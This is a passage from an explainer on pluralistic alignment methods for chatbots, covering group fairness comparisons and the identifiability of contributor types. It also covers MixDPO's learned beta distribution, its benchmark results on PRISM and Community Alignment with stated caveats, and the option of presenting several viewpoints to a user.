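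The rule also requires comparing how satisfied different groups are. A group's choices between A and B show only how its rewards for the two differ, so any claim that one group is worse off than another depends on how the developer puts the groups' rewards on a common scale. The worst-served group may also be one whose views the developer has good reason not to promote, such as the PLURAL respondents who thought bribery justifiable.

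Finding the groups from choices alone may not work on real data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that hidden types of contributor can't be identified from choices between pairs of answers, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. PRISM's ratings of opening messages provide such rankings, but Community Alignment's single choices don't. Knowing which choices came from the same person should help. Chakraborty and colleagues' method uses this information, but they also specified in advance that there were two groups.

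### What MixDPO changes

*MixDPO* does not require groups. Ordinary DPO uses a single $\beta$ for every comparison, which treats every choice as equally decisive. MixDPO instead draws $\beta$ from a distribution that it learns during training, which should keep frequent but weak preferences from outweighing rare but strong ones. The researchers tested lognormal and gamma distributions.

They trained two small models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, on PRISM, on the English part of Community Alignment, and on an Anthropic dataset with a narrower focus. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers before and after preference training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers.

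| Dataset and model | Ordinary DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |

The main result, a gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, is fragile, because a second set of scores in the paper's appendix, for the same models and settings, puts the gain at 5.3 points. Ordinary DPO's score for Llama on Community Alignment also differs by 10 points between the two sets, so differences of a few points mean little. All three versions of Pythia scored below 50% on Community Alignment, which means the judge rated the model worse after preference training. The gamma version also did much worse than ordinary DPO on the Anthropic data.

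After ordinary DPO, the models tended to favor the chosen answers less strongly for contributors from smaller education groups, but the overall average did not show this. On PRISM, MixDPO improved the average that weights each group equally, and it did not lower the overall average.

However, MixDPO can't help a minority that wants a different answer. It predicts the probability of preferring answer A by averaging over many values of $\beta$, and at every value the probability is above one half only if A has the higher reward. If 80% of contributors choose A, the best fit still gives A the higher reward. The researchers acknowledge that they model how strongly people react to a shared idea of quality, rather than disagreement about what quality is, so the method may still help when a minority cares more about something than the majority does.

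For some questions, a chatbot can avoid the choice by describing both answers and saying who tends to hold them. If a user asks whether to follow their father's wishes about marriage, the reasoning on each side may help them more than one side's answer. This approach won't work for a wedding toast. It also requires knowing which views people in the community actually hold, so that the chatbot doesn't invent one for balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found four studies that test whether models cover the range of views people support. All four use a general population, and none tests the range within a particular country or community.
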